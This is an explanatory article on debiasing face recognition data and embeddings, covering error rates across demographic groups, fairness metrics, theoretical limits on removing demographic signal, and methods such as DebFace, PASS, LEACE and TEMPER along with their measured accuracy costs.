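# Do debiased face datasets remain useful? Accuracy and realism after demographic information is removed

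## What does it mean to debias a face dataset, and how is its usefulness measured?

Face recognition software compares face images to identify a person or to check that they are who they claim to be. It learns to do this from a dataset of labelled photographs, and many systems make more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others, for instance with Black women than with white men. Debiasing a face dataset can mean either changing it to reduce these differences or removing signs of race, gender or age from the faces. A dataset can achieve one of these goals without achieving the other.

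### How a recognition network learns

A training set holds several photographs of each of many people, labeled by person. CASIA-WebFace, a small public set from 2014, has about half a million images of 10,000 people. WebFace42M has 42 million images of two million people, according to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025).

The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) that acts as a position in space. These positions are meaningless until training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the embeddings are in the wrong places. One early loss, the triplet loss, uses three images at a time, two of one person and one of someone else. It penalises the network unless the two images of the same person are closer to each other, by a set margin, than either is to the third image.

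Most current systems use a different kind of loss, which treats training as a classification problem. Every person in the training set gets a direction in the space, and each image should point in its own person's direction. For one image of person *y*, the widely used ArcFace loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where θ_y is the angle between the embedding and the right person's direction, the θ_j are the angles to everybody else's, and *s* is a scaling factor. The margin *m* makes the right angle count as larger than it is, so the network has to pull images of one person into a tighter bunch than correct classification alone would need. After training the developers throw the directions away, since the system will have to deal with people it has never seen, and keep only the part that produces embeddings.

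The embedding encodes gender and ethnicity even though the network is never trained to predict them, because the network uses whatever visible cues help it tell people apart.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

To verify a claimed identity, the system compares a new embedding with the template, the embedding it stored when the person enrolled. It accepts the match if their similarity score is above a threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs, two images of the same person, that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs, images of two different people, that it wrongly accepts. The true match rate (TMR) is 1 minus the FNMR, and it means little unless the FMR is reported with it.

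For example, a network might compare five mated pairs, which score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41, and ten non-mated pairs, the highest three of which score 0.62, 0.47 and 0.38. At a threshold of 0.45, it accepts four of the mated pairs and two of the non-mated pairs, so the TMR is 80% and the FMR is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 lowers the TMR to 60% and the FMR to 10%. If five of the non-mated pairs come from group A and five from group B, and the two highest non-mated scores both belong to B, then the same network at the same threshold of 0.45 has an FMR of 40% for B and zero for A.

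Real systems run at far lower rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms. To compare false matches between groups in *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000.

### What unequal errors look like

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the software used for face searches of the UK's Police National Database. This is one-to-many search, so the rates have a slightly different meaning. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that return anyone. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers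 to run 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people not in it, against about 180,000 images.

| Threshold | True positives: Asian | Black | White | False positives: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

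At a threshold of 0.80, the system finds nearly everyone it should in every group, but its false positive rates are unequal. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false positives but makes the miss rates unequal. Error rates also vary within groups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The figures are rough because there were so few volunteers (the standard error on the 5.5% is 1.5 points), but the difference between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be chance.

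The tested version was old. Cognitec was already at version 5.9 and said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. But newer software in general has not eliminated the gaps between groups, which remained in NIST's September 2026 results, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

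Training data are only part of the cause. NIST attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, or a camera not adjusted for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent pictures. They are more common in one group than another when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to that group's non-mated pairs, which are pairs of images of different people. This can happen when the training set has too few people from that group for the network to learn to tell them apart. A better dataset might fix that part of the problem.

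### Three operations under one name

Rebalancing changes how many people or images of each group the dataset holds. BalancedFace-4, for example, has about 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities in roughly equal numbers across four bands of skin tone. Rebalancing leaves the faces unchanged, along with the demographic signal, which is whatever in an image or embedding lets a classifier predict the person's group. An embedding from a network trained on perfectly balanced data can still reveal the person's gender.

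Removal tries to erase that demographic signal, either by editing the images before training, so that a face no longer looks recognisably male or female, for example, or by transforming the embeddings after the network has produced them. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a transform to avoid retraining a deployed network, which would change every embedding and require everyone to enrol again. Strictly speaking, this debiases the stored templates rather than the dataset. Removal is measured by leakage, the accuracy with which a newly trained classifier can still predict the attribute. Some loss of recognition accuracy is unavoidable, because anything that identifies a person completely also identifies their group. Removal doesn't change how many people from each group are in the dataset, and it doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups.

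Replacement swaps the real people for synthetic identities, which are nonexistent people each shown in several generated images. The maker can decide how many of each group to produce, so replacement often includes rebalancing. Unlike the other operations, it also addresses consent. MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, two large and widely used datasets, were withdrawn by their creators because the people pictured had never agreed to be included. Synthetic faces still have a visible gender and ethnicity, so the demographic signal remains. Most generators were also trained on real photographs, such as those in CASIA-WebFace, and may have picked up their imbalances.

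### Three meanings of "still good enough"

Any change to the faces makes it necessary to check fidelity, or how well the new faces substitute for real ones. Papers measure it in three ways, which can give conflicting results.

Realistic appearance is the usual one for generated images, and its standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify everyday objects, and treats the features that come out as two clouds of points. With μ_r and Σ_r for the mean and covariance of the real cloud, and μ_g and Σ_g for the generated one,

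$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the two sets differ on average, and the second (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal) grows when they vary in different ways. Lower is better, and zero means that both sets have the same centre and the same spread. Because FID compares whole collections, it does not measure whether two pictures labelled as one person look like the same person. Debiasing can also worsen FID even if every face looks perfect, because a set with equal numbers of every group differs in demographics from an unbalanced reference set.

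Researchers usually check whether identity is consistent across images by using an existing recognition network to score the similarity between a face before and after editing, or between several generated images of one synthetic person. A high score is not enough, since fifty near-copies of one portrait would score very well, but a network trained on them would learn almost nothing about how a face changes with age, light or angle. Kim and colleagues describe a tension between consistent identity and diverse images. The recognition network used for scoring also has demographic errors of its own. If it tends to give high similarity scores to different people in some group, it will tend to overstate how well their identities were preserved.

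The most important measure of a training set is the accuracy of a model trained on it. Researchers train a fixed network design from scratch on the altered or synthetic data and test it on real faces. They then do the same with a real dataset of similar size, and the difference is the loss in accuracy due to the change. The measured loss depends heavily on the test.

### The test sets, and why the easy ones stop being informative

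Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the classic benchmark, has over 13,000 web photographs, with more than one image for about 1,680 people. The standard test consists of 6,000 pairs, half of them mated, and the score is accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly. The photographs are of high quality, and modern networks judge nearly all the pairs correctly. In Kim and colleagues' figures, a large network reaches 99.83% and one sixty times smaller reaches 99.55%, a difference of about 17 pairs. LFW also has only 3,000 non-mated pairs, too few to measure an FMR of one in 10,000.

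Other benchmarks use more difficult pairs of faces than LFW. CPLFW and CALFW are variants of LFW with large differences in pose and age, respectively. AgeDB also tests age, and CFP-FP matches frontal faces with profiles. Reporting only LFW accuracy can hide most of what a replacement dataset loses. When Kim and colleagues compared CASIA-WebFace with Vec2Face, a synthetic set of the same size, Vec2Face scored half a point lower on LFW (98.87% against 99.38%) but almost eight points lower on CFP-FP (88.97% against 96.91%).

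IJB-C is closer to operational use. It covers 3,531 people in about 138,000 images and 11,000 videos, many of poor quality, and combines the images of a person into one template before comparing. Results are usually reported as the true match rate (TMR) at a false match rate of 0.01%. The best published TMR is 89.84% for training on CASIA-WebFace and 97.99% for training on WebFace42M, so the benchmark can still separate better training datasets from worse ones.

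Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) is the usual test for gaps between groups. It has separate sets of pairs for four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Its weakness is its small size. Öztürk and colleagues point out that only 12 non-mated pairs determine the threshold at an FMR of 0.1%, so they do not report results at stricter FMRs.

### Putting a number on unfairness

The most common summary of differences between groups is the standard deviation of their accuracies. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) trained an ArcFace network on BalancedFace-4 and tested it on RFW. Accuracy was 95.91% for Caucasian, 94.41% for Indian, 93.01% for Asian and 92.40% for African faces. The mean is 93.93% and the standard deviation is 1.35 points, which seems small. At an FMR of 1%, the same network's TMRs were 91.35%, 88.47%, 82.06% and 80.10% for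 the same groups, with a standard deviation of 4.58 points. Accuracy hid most of this gap because it averages over same-person and different-person pairs at a lenient threshold.

A standard deviation also doesn't account for how large the rates are. Two points of spread is trivial for rates around 90% but large for rates around 3%. Dividing the worst group's rate by the best group's fixes that, but Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) object in *Sum of Group Error Differences* that this ratio ignores every group in between. The ratio is also undefined when the best group has no errors, as with white subjects in the British police test at a threshold of 0.85.

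Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, therefore borrowed the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality. For *n* groups with error rates x_1 to x_n and mean x̄, it is

$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

It is zero when all groups have the same error rate and one when a single group has all the errors; the factor n/(n−1) corrects for the small number of groups. Part 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), the international standard on the subject, includes it among its measures for more than two groups.

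The standard deviation and the Gini index can give opposite results. When the threshold in the police test drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the standard deviation of the three ethnic groups' false positive rates rises from 2.3 to 17.1 points, which suggests a much less fair system, while the Gini index falls from 0.57 to 0.37, which suggests a fairer one. Both changes occur because false positives rise about ninefold for Black subjects and almost three-hundredfold for white subjects, whose rate started near zero. A paper that reports a better Gini index without the underlying error rates may be describing a similar rise in errors.

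## Can a system recognise people without knowing their demographic group?

A system cannot recognise people perfectly if it must be impossible for anyone to work out their demographic group from the stored template. How much accuracy it loses depends on who is trying to infer the group and on whether the system has to name people or only compare two photographs.

### Why identity gives away the group

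Öztürk and colleagues state the argument using entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H. Let Y be a person's identity, C their recorded group and R their template.

1. Each person has one recorded group, so knowing Y means knowing C.
2. If recognition is perfect, R determines Y. It then determines C as well, and the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing the template, H(C | R), is zero.
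3. If removal is perfect, the template is independent of the group, so seeing it leaves the uncertainty where it was: H(C | R) = H(C).
4. H(C) is greater than zero whenever at least two groups have people in them, so recognition and removal cannot both be perfect.

For example, suppose a system has to recognise two men, Adam and Ben, and two women, Carla and Dina, who all appear equally often. If their codes are independent of gender, each code must be as common among the men as among the women. The two men have at most two codes between them, so the whole group has at most two, and each man shares his code with a woman. The system might give one code to Adam and Carla and the other to Ben and Dina. It could then tell Adam from Ben, but not Adam from Carla.

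The minimum loss can be worked out in bits. If the template is independent of the group, the information I(Y; R) that it holds about identity satisfies

$$I(Y;R)=I(Y;R\mid C)\le H(Y\mid C)=H(Y)-H(C)$$

Telling apart four equally likely people, two men and two women, takes two bits of information, one of which is gender. Telling apart the two million people in WebFace42M takes about 21 bits. Removing gender would lose at least one of those bits if men and women were equally common, and removing a label with four equally sized ethnic groups would lose at least two.

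Age is a partial exception because it changes between photographs of the same person. A template that identifies someone perfectly reveals only as much about their age as knowing who they are would.

The proof also assumes an attacker who knows everybody. If a system gave each person a random 20-digit number and reproduced it from every photograph of them, anyone with a list of names and numbers could look up a person's gender. By the proof's definition, the number therefore reveals gender completely. But someone who had only studied *other* people's numbers would do no better than chance on a new one. Researchers normally measure leakage with this less informed attacker, and the proof does not rule out a system that recognises people perfectly while keeping this attacker at chance. Such a system is hard to build because a network has to produce nearly the same code from different pictures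 of someone it has never seen, and many of the facial features it could use for this differ between groups.

Low leakage doesn't protect everyone. Öztürk and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has a template of the same person, labelled with their demographic group, can match the new template to it and learn the group.

The argument also makes demographic information a strange measure of bias. Li and Abd-Almageed (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, define the bias of a representation R as I(R; Z)/H(Z), the fraction of the uncertainty about a protected attribute Z that R removes. They say a score of zero is unattainable in practice. A system that recognised everyone correctly, whatever their group, would get the maximum bias score of one.

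### The cost in false matches

Demographic information helps a face verification system distinguish people who belong to different groups. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much this helps.

Suppose there are *g* groups of equal size and the network never confuses people from different groups. Two people from the same group falsely match at a rate *f*. A random pair comes from the same group with probability 1/*g*, so the overall false match rate (FMR) is *f*/*g*. If the demographic signal is completely removed and the rest of each template is unchanged, pairs from different groups score just like pairs from the same group, and the overall FMR at a fixed threshold rises to *f*. Removing gender therefore doubles it, removing a four-way ethnicity label quadruples it, and removing both multiplies it by eight.

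Restoring the old FMR requires a stricter threshold, which rejects more mated pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of mated pairs and of non-mated pairs from the same group both follow bell curves. The mated mean is seven non-mated standard deviations above the non-mated mean, and the mated curve is one and a half times as wide. With four groups and a target FMR of 0.01%, the threshold has to rise from 3.35 to 3.72 standard deviations above the non-mated mean, which raises the FNMR from about 0.8% to 1.4%. The FNMR would rise less with a network that separates mated from non-mated pairs more cleanly.

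Real data depart from this model in several ways:

- **Networks do sometimes confuse people from different groups.** Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022), in *Feature Vector Clustering*, a presentation for the US Department of Homeland Security, report that 80% of face recognition's false positives were between people of the same race and gender. If that share held in a population of four equal groups, removal would multiply the FMR by 3.2 instead of four.
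- **Groups are rarely equal in size.** If 90% of people belong to one of two groups, 82% of random pairs already come from a single group, and the factor is only 1.2.
- **Removal may damage other information.** Features that reveal gender can also help to tell two women apart, and losing them raises the false match rate within groups too. This can push the cost above the estimate.

The rise also matters less in some uses. Vemury and colleagues note that someone using a stolen driving licence would look for one from a person of similar gender, race and age rather than pick one at random. A system designed for an FMR of one in 1,000 over all pairs might give that impostor odds nearer to one in ten. Removing demographic information gives such an impostor no extra help, because they already resemble the licence holder demographically.

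A search of a large mixed database does produce the additional false matches, but a human reviewer can quickly reject many of them, such as a woman offered as a match for a man. Reviewers are much worse at rejecting lookalikes from the same group. Vemury and colleagues cite a study by White and colleagues in which users of face recognition software made errors 50% to 60% of the time.

### What removal buys

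Suppose that removal succeeds and that templates have the same distribution in every group. A non-mated pair within a group consists of two people's templates drawn from that distribution, so the scores of these pairs also have the same distribution in every group. Every group therefore has the same FMR at any given threshold, and so do pairs from two different groups.

Equal FMRs across groups of this kind solve a problem that better training data alone might not. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* that if a most-wanted list is mostly male, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to be mistaken for someone on it, even if the algorithm is equally good at telling men apart and telling women apart. If a list has 9,000 men and 1,000 women, the within-group FMR is one in 100,000 for both,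 and the algorithm never confuses the sexes, a search for an innocent man returns 0.09 false matches on average and a search for an innocent woman returns 0.01. After full removal at the same threshold, both return 0.1. This closes the gap by making results worse, tenfold for women and slightly for men, which is known as levelling down.

The same reasoning does not work for the FNMR, which depends on how much images of *one* person vary. Suppose templates are directions on a circle, spread evenly over 360 degrees for both men and women, and the system accepts any two within 18 degrees of each other. The FMR is then 10% for both groups. If each man's images are all within 5 degrees of his usual direction, any two are at most 10 degrees apart, so his FNMR is zero. If each woman's images are spread evenly up to 20 degrees either side of hers, the system rejects about 30% of her mated pairs.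 Gender cannot be inferred from a single template, but all the false non-matches are women's. Worse lighting in one group's photographs could cause this.

Öztürk and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern. Their method nearly equalised the false match rates of men and women, but the false non-match rate was still 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men.

Removing most of the demographic information also doesn't guarantee that groups will have similar false match rates. If the best possible classifier guesses gender correctly 52.5% of the time, where chance is 50%, some set of templates can be five percentage points more common in one group than in the other. Because each comparison involves two templates, the groups' false match rates could in principle differ by almost ten points, about a thousand times the typical target of 0.01%. These rates therefore still need to be measured directly,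 even when leakage is low.

### What the general theorems say about faces

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound for classifiers that predict a yes-or-no label. They assume demographic parity, meaning that the classifier answers yes equally often in both groups. If the true proportions of yes are b₀ and b₁, the two groups' error rates satisfy

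$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge |b_0-b_1|$$

A classifier that outputs yes at the same rate *p* in both groups has an error rate of at least |*p* − b₀| in one group and |*p* − b₁| in the other, where b₀ and b₁ are the proportions of each group for which yes is correct. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |b₀ − b₁|, whatever the value of *p*.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census data from 1994, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. Any classifier with demographic parity, meaning it predicts high earnings equally often for both sexes, must therefore have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 19.7 points. They trained a network to predict income while making gender hard for a second network to infer. At the strongest setting, the difference between the sexes in predicted high earners fell from 18.9 points to 2.8, while the summed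 error rose from 27.5 points to 36.0. The difference in error rates between men and women hardly changed, going from 11.5 points to 11.2.

For recognition, the bound depends on what counts as the label. If the task is to name the person in a photograph, the label is their identity. Zhao and Gordon's proofs assume two possible labels, but the same reasoning works with more. A system whose templates are independent of gender gives each name equally often to men and women. If it answers with a man's name 60% of the time, it can correctly name at most 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Its average accuracy over the two groups is therefore at most 50%, or 1/*g* with *g* groups.

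This comes from losing the same single bit that doubled the FMR, although it seems far worse. An identification system that has narrowed the answer down to Adam or Carla has to guess, and is wrong half the time. A verification system doesn't have to choose between them, so it accepts Adam's photograph for Adam and makes a mistake only if Carla tries to pass as him.

Unlike an average in bits, the bound on naming also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If only 1% of people are women, gender carries just 0.08 bits of information on average, so removing it appears to have almost no effect. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) criticises bounds based on mutual information for this reason.

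In verification, the label is whether two images show the same person. If the test has the same proportion of mated pairs for every group, b₀ equals b₁, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero and places no limit on accuracy.

They also proved that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the errors that even the best decision rule for each group would make, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the two groups' best rules. Hiding the group shrinks the second term. But verification compares a *pair* of templates, and the circle example shows that two groups can have identical distributions of single templates and very different distributions of mated pairs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee equal FNMRs.

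In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) plot every possible representation by how much it reveals about the label and about the protected attribute. When the two are related, a representation generally cannot reveal everything about the label and nothing about the attribute. A person's identity determines their recorded group, so a template that keeps all of the identity information also keeps all of the group information. The main analysis assumes that the input determines both label and attribute, which is reasonable for a clear portrait but not for a blurred frame from a security camera. However, the researchers say that dropping this assumption does not fundamentally change their conclusions.

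A more awkward problem for recognition is that they reach intermediate trade-offs by choosing at random between two representations. This works when a classifier processes one image at a time. But in verification, two photographs of the same person could be given different representations, and the system could no longer compare them.

### Equal errors are a different goal

None of these results shows that a system must choose between accuracy and equal error rates. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes demographic parity from equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true label. In verification, that means equal FMRs and equal FNMRs. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors in any group, but it violates demographic parity whenever the proportions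 of true labels differ between groups.

For each task, Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate one limit for an ideal classifier that has access to the true labels and another for the best classifier that can be learned from the available images. More or better data might make performance between the two limits possible.

A perfect classifier would not have to give up accuracy for equality, but their experiments show that an imperfect one may have to, depending on the task. In one experiment, the task was to predict sex from a face, with race as the protected attribute. They found no trade-off between accuracy and equalised odds, and their estimate of the best learnable classifier reached 97.9% accuracy with an average gap of 1.1 points. In another, the task was to predict whether a celebrity had high cheekbones, and the groups were combinations of sex and age. There the best learnable classifier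 was about 20 points less accurate than the ideal one under a weak fairness requirement, and about 40 points less accurate under a strong one.

Neither task involved recognising individuals, so the numbers don't carry over to face verification, but the distinction between removing demographic signal and rebalancing a dataset does. The conflict between preserving identity and hiding group limits how much demographic signal can be removed, but it gives no reason to expect the same loss of accuracy from rebalancing.

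### How much of a face score depends on race and gender

The theorems do not show how heavily existing systems rely on demographic features. In 2020, Howard and colleagues measured this for five commercial face recognition algorithms and, for comparison, a commercial iris recognition algorithm. The manufacturers do not reveal their templates, so the researchers could use only similarity scores.

They compared images of 333 volunteers and calculated an average score for every pair of people, which gave a table of 333 rows and columns for each algorithm. They then used principal component analysis, a method that breaks such a table down into separate patterns, or components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. For every component *k* they calculated a clustering index C_k. It is zero if people within a race and gender group vary as much as people in general, and one if everyone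 in a group has the same value. Weighting each index by the component's variance σ_k² gives the proportion of all score variation that is due to demographic clustering:

$$C_{\mathrm{tot}}=\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2 C_k}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The average was 10% for the face algorithms, ranging from 6% to 14%, and under 2% for the iris algorithm. About 14 of the 333 face components showed more clustering than expected from random grouping, compared with one for the iris algorithm.

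The iris result shows that recognition can be accurate without sorting people by group. Iris texture forms largely by chance during development, so it behaves much like the random numbers described earlier. Face shape is more strongly inherited, and it is unclear how close a face algorithm could come to doing the same.

Howard and colleagues tried a rough version of this by rebuilding the scores without the clustered components. Pairs of different people of the same race and gender then scored more like other non-mated pairs, but mated and non-mated scores also moved closer together. The researchers expected only a modest loss of performance. That seems an optimistic inference from this test, because each face score was an average over 72 comparisons, which smooths out the effect of the bad photographs that cause many false non-matches. The discarded components also held 38% of the variation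 on average, far more than the 10% due to clustering, so much of the discarded variation was unrelated to race or gender.

The 10% refers to patterns in scores, so it doesn't measure leakage either. A classifier with access to the templates might find demographic signal that doesn't appear in those patterns.

Vemury and colleagues later applied the idea directly to the embeddings of two ArcFace networks. They identified the clustered components in one set of volunteers, removed them, and tested the same transformation on different people. All five of their fairness measures improved for both networks, including on the new people. But they set those measures to count only false matches, so the results don't show how many more genuine users the system would reject.

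## How much accuracy is lost when demographic signal is removed from embeddings?

When TEMPER, the best method tested so far, removes nearly all the gender information from a modern network's embeddings, the true match rate (TMR) falls from 97.6% to 82.4%. When it removes most of the information, the TMR falls only to 92.1%. Öztürk and colleagues, who developed TEMPER, measured both figures in 2026 at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. Earlier papers reported smaller losses, but their methods left much more demographic signal in place, and some of their tests failed to detect it.

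### Training the network against a demographic classifier

Gong, Liu and Jain (2019), in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, introduced DebFace, which builds removal into the training of the recognition network. DebFace turns each photograph into four lists of 512 numbers, one each for identity, gender, age and race, and a separate classifier learns to predict each attribute from its own list. To keep gender out of the identity list, the training procedure also runs the gender classifier on that list, and penalises the network unless the classifier's answer is completely undecided. If the classifier gives probabilities p_1 to p_K to the K possible groups, the penalty is

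$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. Setting a network against a classifier like this is called adversarial training.

Debiasing removed part of the demographic signal. A new classifier trained on the debiased identity embeddings got gender right 73.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% for embeddings from an ordinary network of the same design. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 61.8% for race and from 78.1% to 49.9% for age group. The loss of recognition accuracy was small, at 0.4 points on LFW, the easy benchmark. On IJB-C, the true match rate fell from 92.9% to 89.5% at a false match rate of 0.1%, but rose from 80.2% to 82.0% at a false match rate of 0.001%.

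Gong and colleagues then recombined the gender and race lists with the identity list. This raised LFW accuracy slightly above the ordinary network's and recovered all the accuracy lost on IJB-C, so the missing accuracy had come from gender and race. Without those lists, a larger share of DebFace's false matches were between people from different demographic groups.

The evidence that DebFace was fairer is mixed. Its accuracy varied less across 48 combinations of gender, race and age, partly because accuracy fell for the groups with the most images. On RFW, the benchmark with four ethnic groups, Gong and colleagues also compared DebFace with an earlier method that adjusts the training margin by race. They reported a standard deviation between groups of 0.83 points for DebFace and 0.93 for the earlier method, but the four accuracies they list for the earlier method give 0.63. By those figures,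 DebFace was less accurate for every group, and its accuracy varied more between groups.

### Adversarial training on finished embeddings

Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so *PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network unchanged and trains one small extra layer that converts each 512-number embedding into 256 numbers. An identity classifier trains the layer to keep people distinguishable, while several gender classifiers try to predict gender from its output. The layer is penalized based on the gender classifier it fools least.

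Dhar and colleagues noticed a problem with retraining all the gender classifiers together. Suppose the layer has concentrated gender in one set of directions, A. The classifiers learn to use A, so the layer moves the signal to another set, B. The classifiers then all learn B and forget A, and the layer can move the signal back. The researchers therefore retrained one classifier at a time, so that some of the others could still detect gender in the old directions.

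Retraining the adversaries in turn removed much more gender information than retraining them all together. On ArcFace embeddings, a new classifier predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy before any removal, 81.8% after the adversaries were retrained together, and 73.7% after they were retrained in turn. The true match rate on IJB-C fell by only 1.2 points, from 97.4% to 96.2%, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

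The gap between men's and women's TMRs shrank from 1.3 points to 1.0 at that FMR, but at an FMR of 0.01% it grew from 1.5 to 2.3. On embeddings from a second network, Crystalface, PASS closed a 2.8-point gap by lowering both groups' TMRs to 90.9%, from 95.2% for men and 92.4% for women.

PASS did much worse when Öztürk and colleagues ran its public code on their own embeddings. Its lowest gender leakage was 91.0%, and at that point the TMR had fallen to 77.1%. The two studies used different networks and data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Dhar and colleagues' test may also have missed much of the gender signal, since their classifier was right only 82% of the time on untouched embeddings, whereas the strongest one in the later study reached 96%.

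### Linear erasure

Some methods remove the demographic signal with a direct calculation. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, which amounts to finding a direction **w** along which the groups differ. It then deletes each embedding's component in that direction:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

INLP repeats the process, each time training another classifier on what is left. LEACE, published in 2023, needs no repetition and makes the average embedding of every group the same while changing individual embeddings as little as possible. A linear classifier trained on the result in the usual way predicts a person's group no better than one that ignores the embedding.

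Nonlinear classifiers can still recover demographic information after LEACE is applied. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, with men at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would remove nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives a positive result for every man and a negative one for every woman.

Real face embeddings have the same weakness. Öztürk and colleagues found that LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing. A neural network trained on the same data still reached 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before. The TMR stayed at 97.6%, so anyone who had tried only the linear classifier would think LEACE had protected privacy without reducing matching accuracy. Twenty rounds of INLP also reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to chance, but the strongest attacker still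 reached 95.8%.

### Dropping dimensions

A cruder approach is to shorten the embedding, for instance by keeping only its first *k* principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most. This uses no demographic labels, yet Öztürk and colleagues found that it reduces leakage considerably:

| Dimensions kept | TMR on IJB-C | Gender leakage | Ethnicity leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (all) | 97.6% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
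| 128 | 97.0% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| 62 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 57.6% |
| 42 | 92.0% | 70.7% | 48.5% |
| 22 | 82.3% | 58.4% | 35.1% |

Chance is 50% for gender and 25% for the four ethnic groups. The number of dimensions seems to matter more than which ones remain, since picking coordinates at random works almost as well. At any given length, the TMR was at most 6 points lower with random picks, and leakage differed by at most 5 points.

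Methods that use labels to decide what to drop can do worse than a method that ignores them. IVE removes the coordinates most useful for predicting gender, as ranked by a set of decision trees, and Multi-IVE does the same with principal components. When Multi-IVE kept 128 components, gender leakage was 75.2% and the TMR was 90.2%. Keeping the first 42 components, without using gender labels, gave lower leakage and a higher TMR.

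Öztürk and colleagues therefore used principal components and random coordinates as controls, and credited a method's use of labels only if it kept a higher TMR than both at the same leakage. Between 54.6% and 91.0% gender leakage, the controls beat every version of PASS, IVE, Multi-IVE and another method, DVPF, apart from three versions of IVE. But when embeddings are shortened enough to bring gender leakage near chance, principal components keep a TMR of only 5.1%.

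### How TEMPER works

TEMPER combines a shorter embedding with adversarial training. It turns an embedding *x* into a template of *k* numbers,

$$r(x)=\frac{Wx+b}{\lVert Wx+b\rVert}$$

where *W* is a table of *k* by 512 numbers, *b* is a fixed shift, and the division rescales the template to length one. Training starts with *W* set to keep the first *k* principal components, so the templates can already recognise people. It then adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce a loss with three main parts.

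- **Uncertainty about the group.** A separate classifier tries to predict gender or ethnicity from the template. The loss falls as the entropy of its prediction rises, so it is lowest when the classifier gives every group the same probability. A weight λ sets how much this part counts.
- **Similarity within a person.** Giving everyone the same template would fool the classifier perfectly. To discourage that, the loss includes the average of (*r*_i·*r*_j − *x*_i·*x*_j)² over mated pairs, which is small only if two images of one person are about as similar after the change as they were before. Identical templates would make every pair perfectly similar and so incur a penalty.
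- **Reconstruction.** A second network tries to rebuild the original embedding from a noisy copy of the template and a small separate code for the group. This encourages the template to keep other information.

Training alternates between three updates to the classifier and one to *W* and *b*. The classifier trains partly on templates from earlier steps so that it can still detect the signal where it used to be. Each batch has equal numbers of people from every group. The classifier and the reconstruction network are no longer needed after training.

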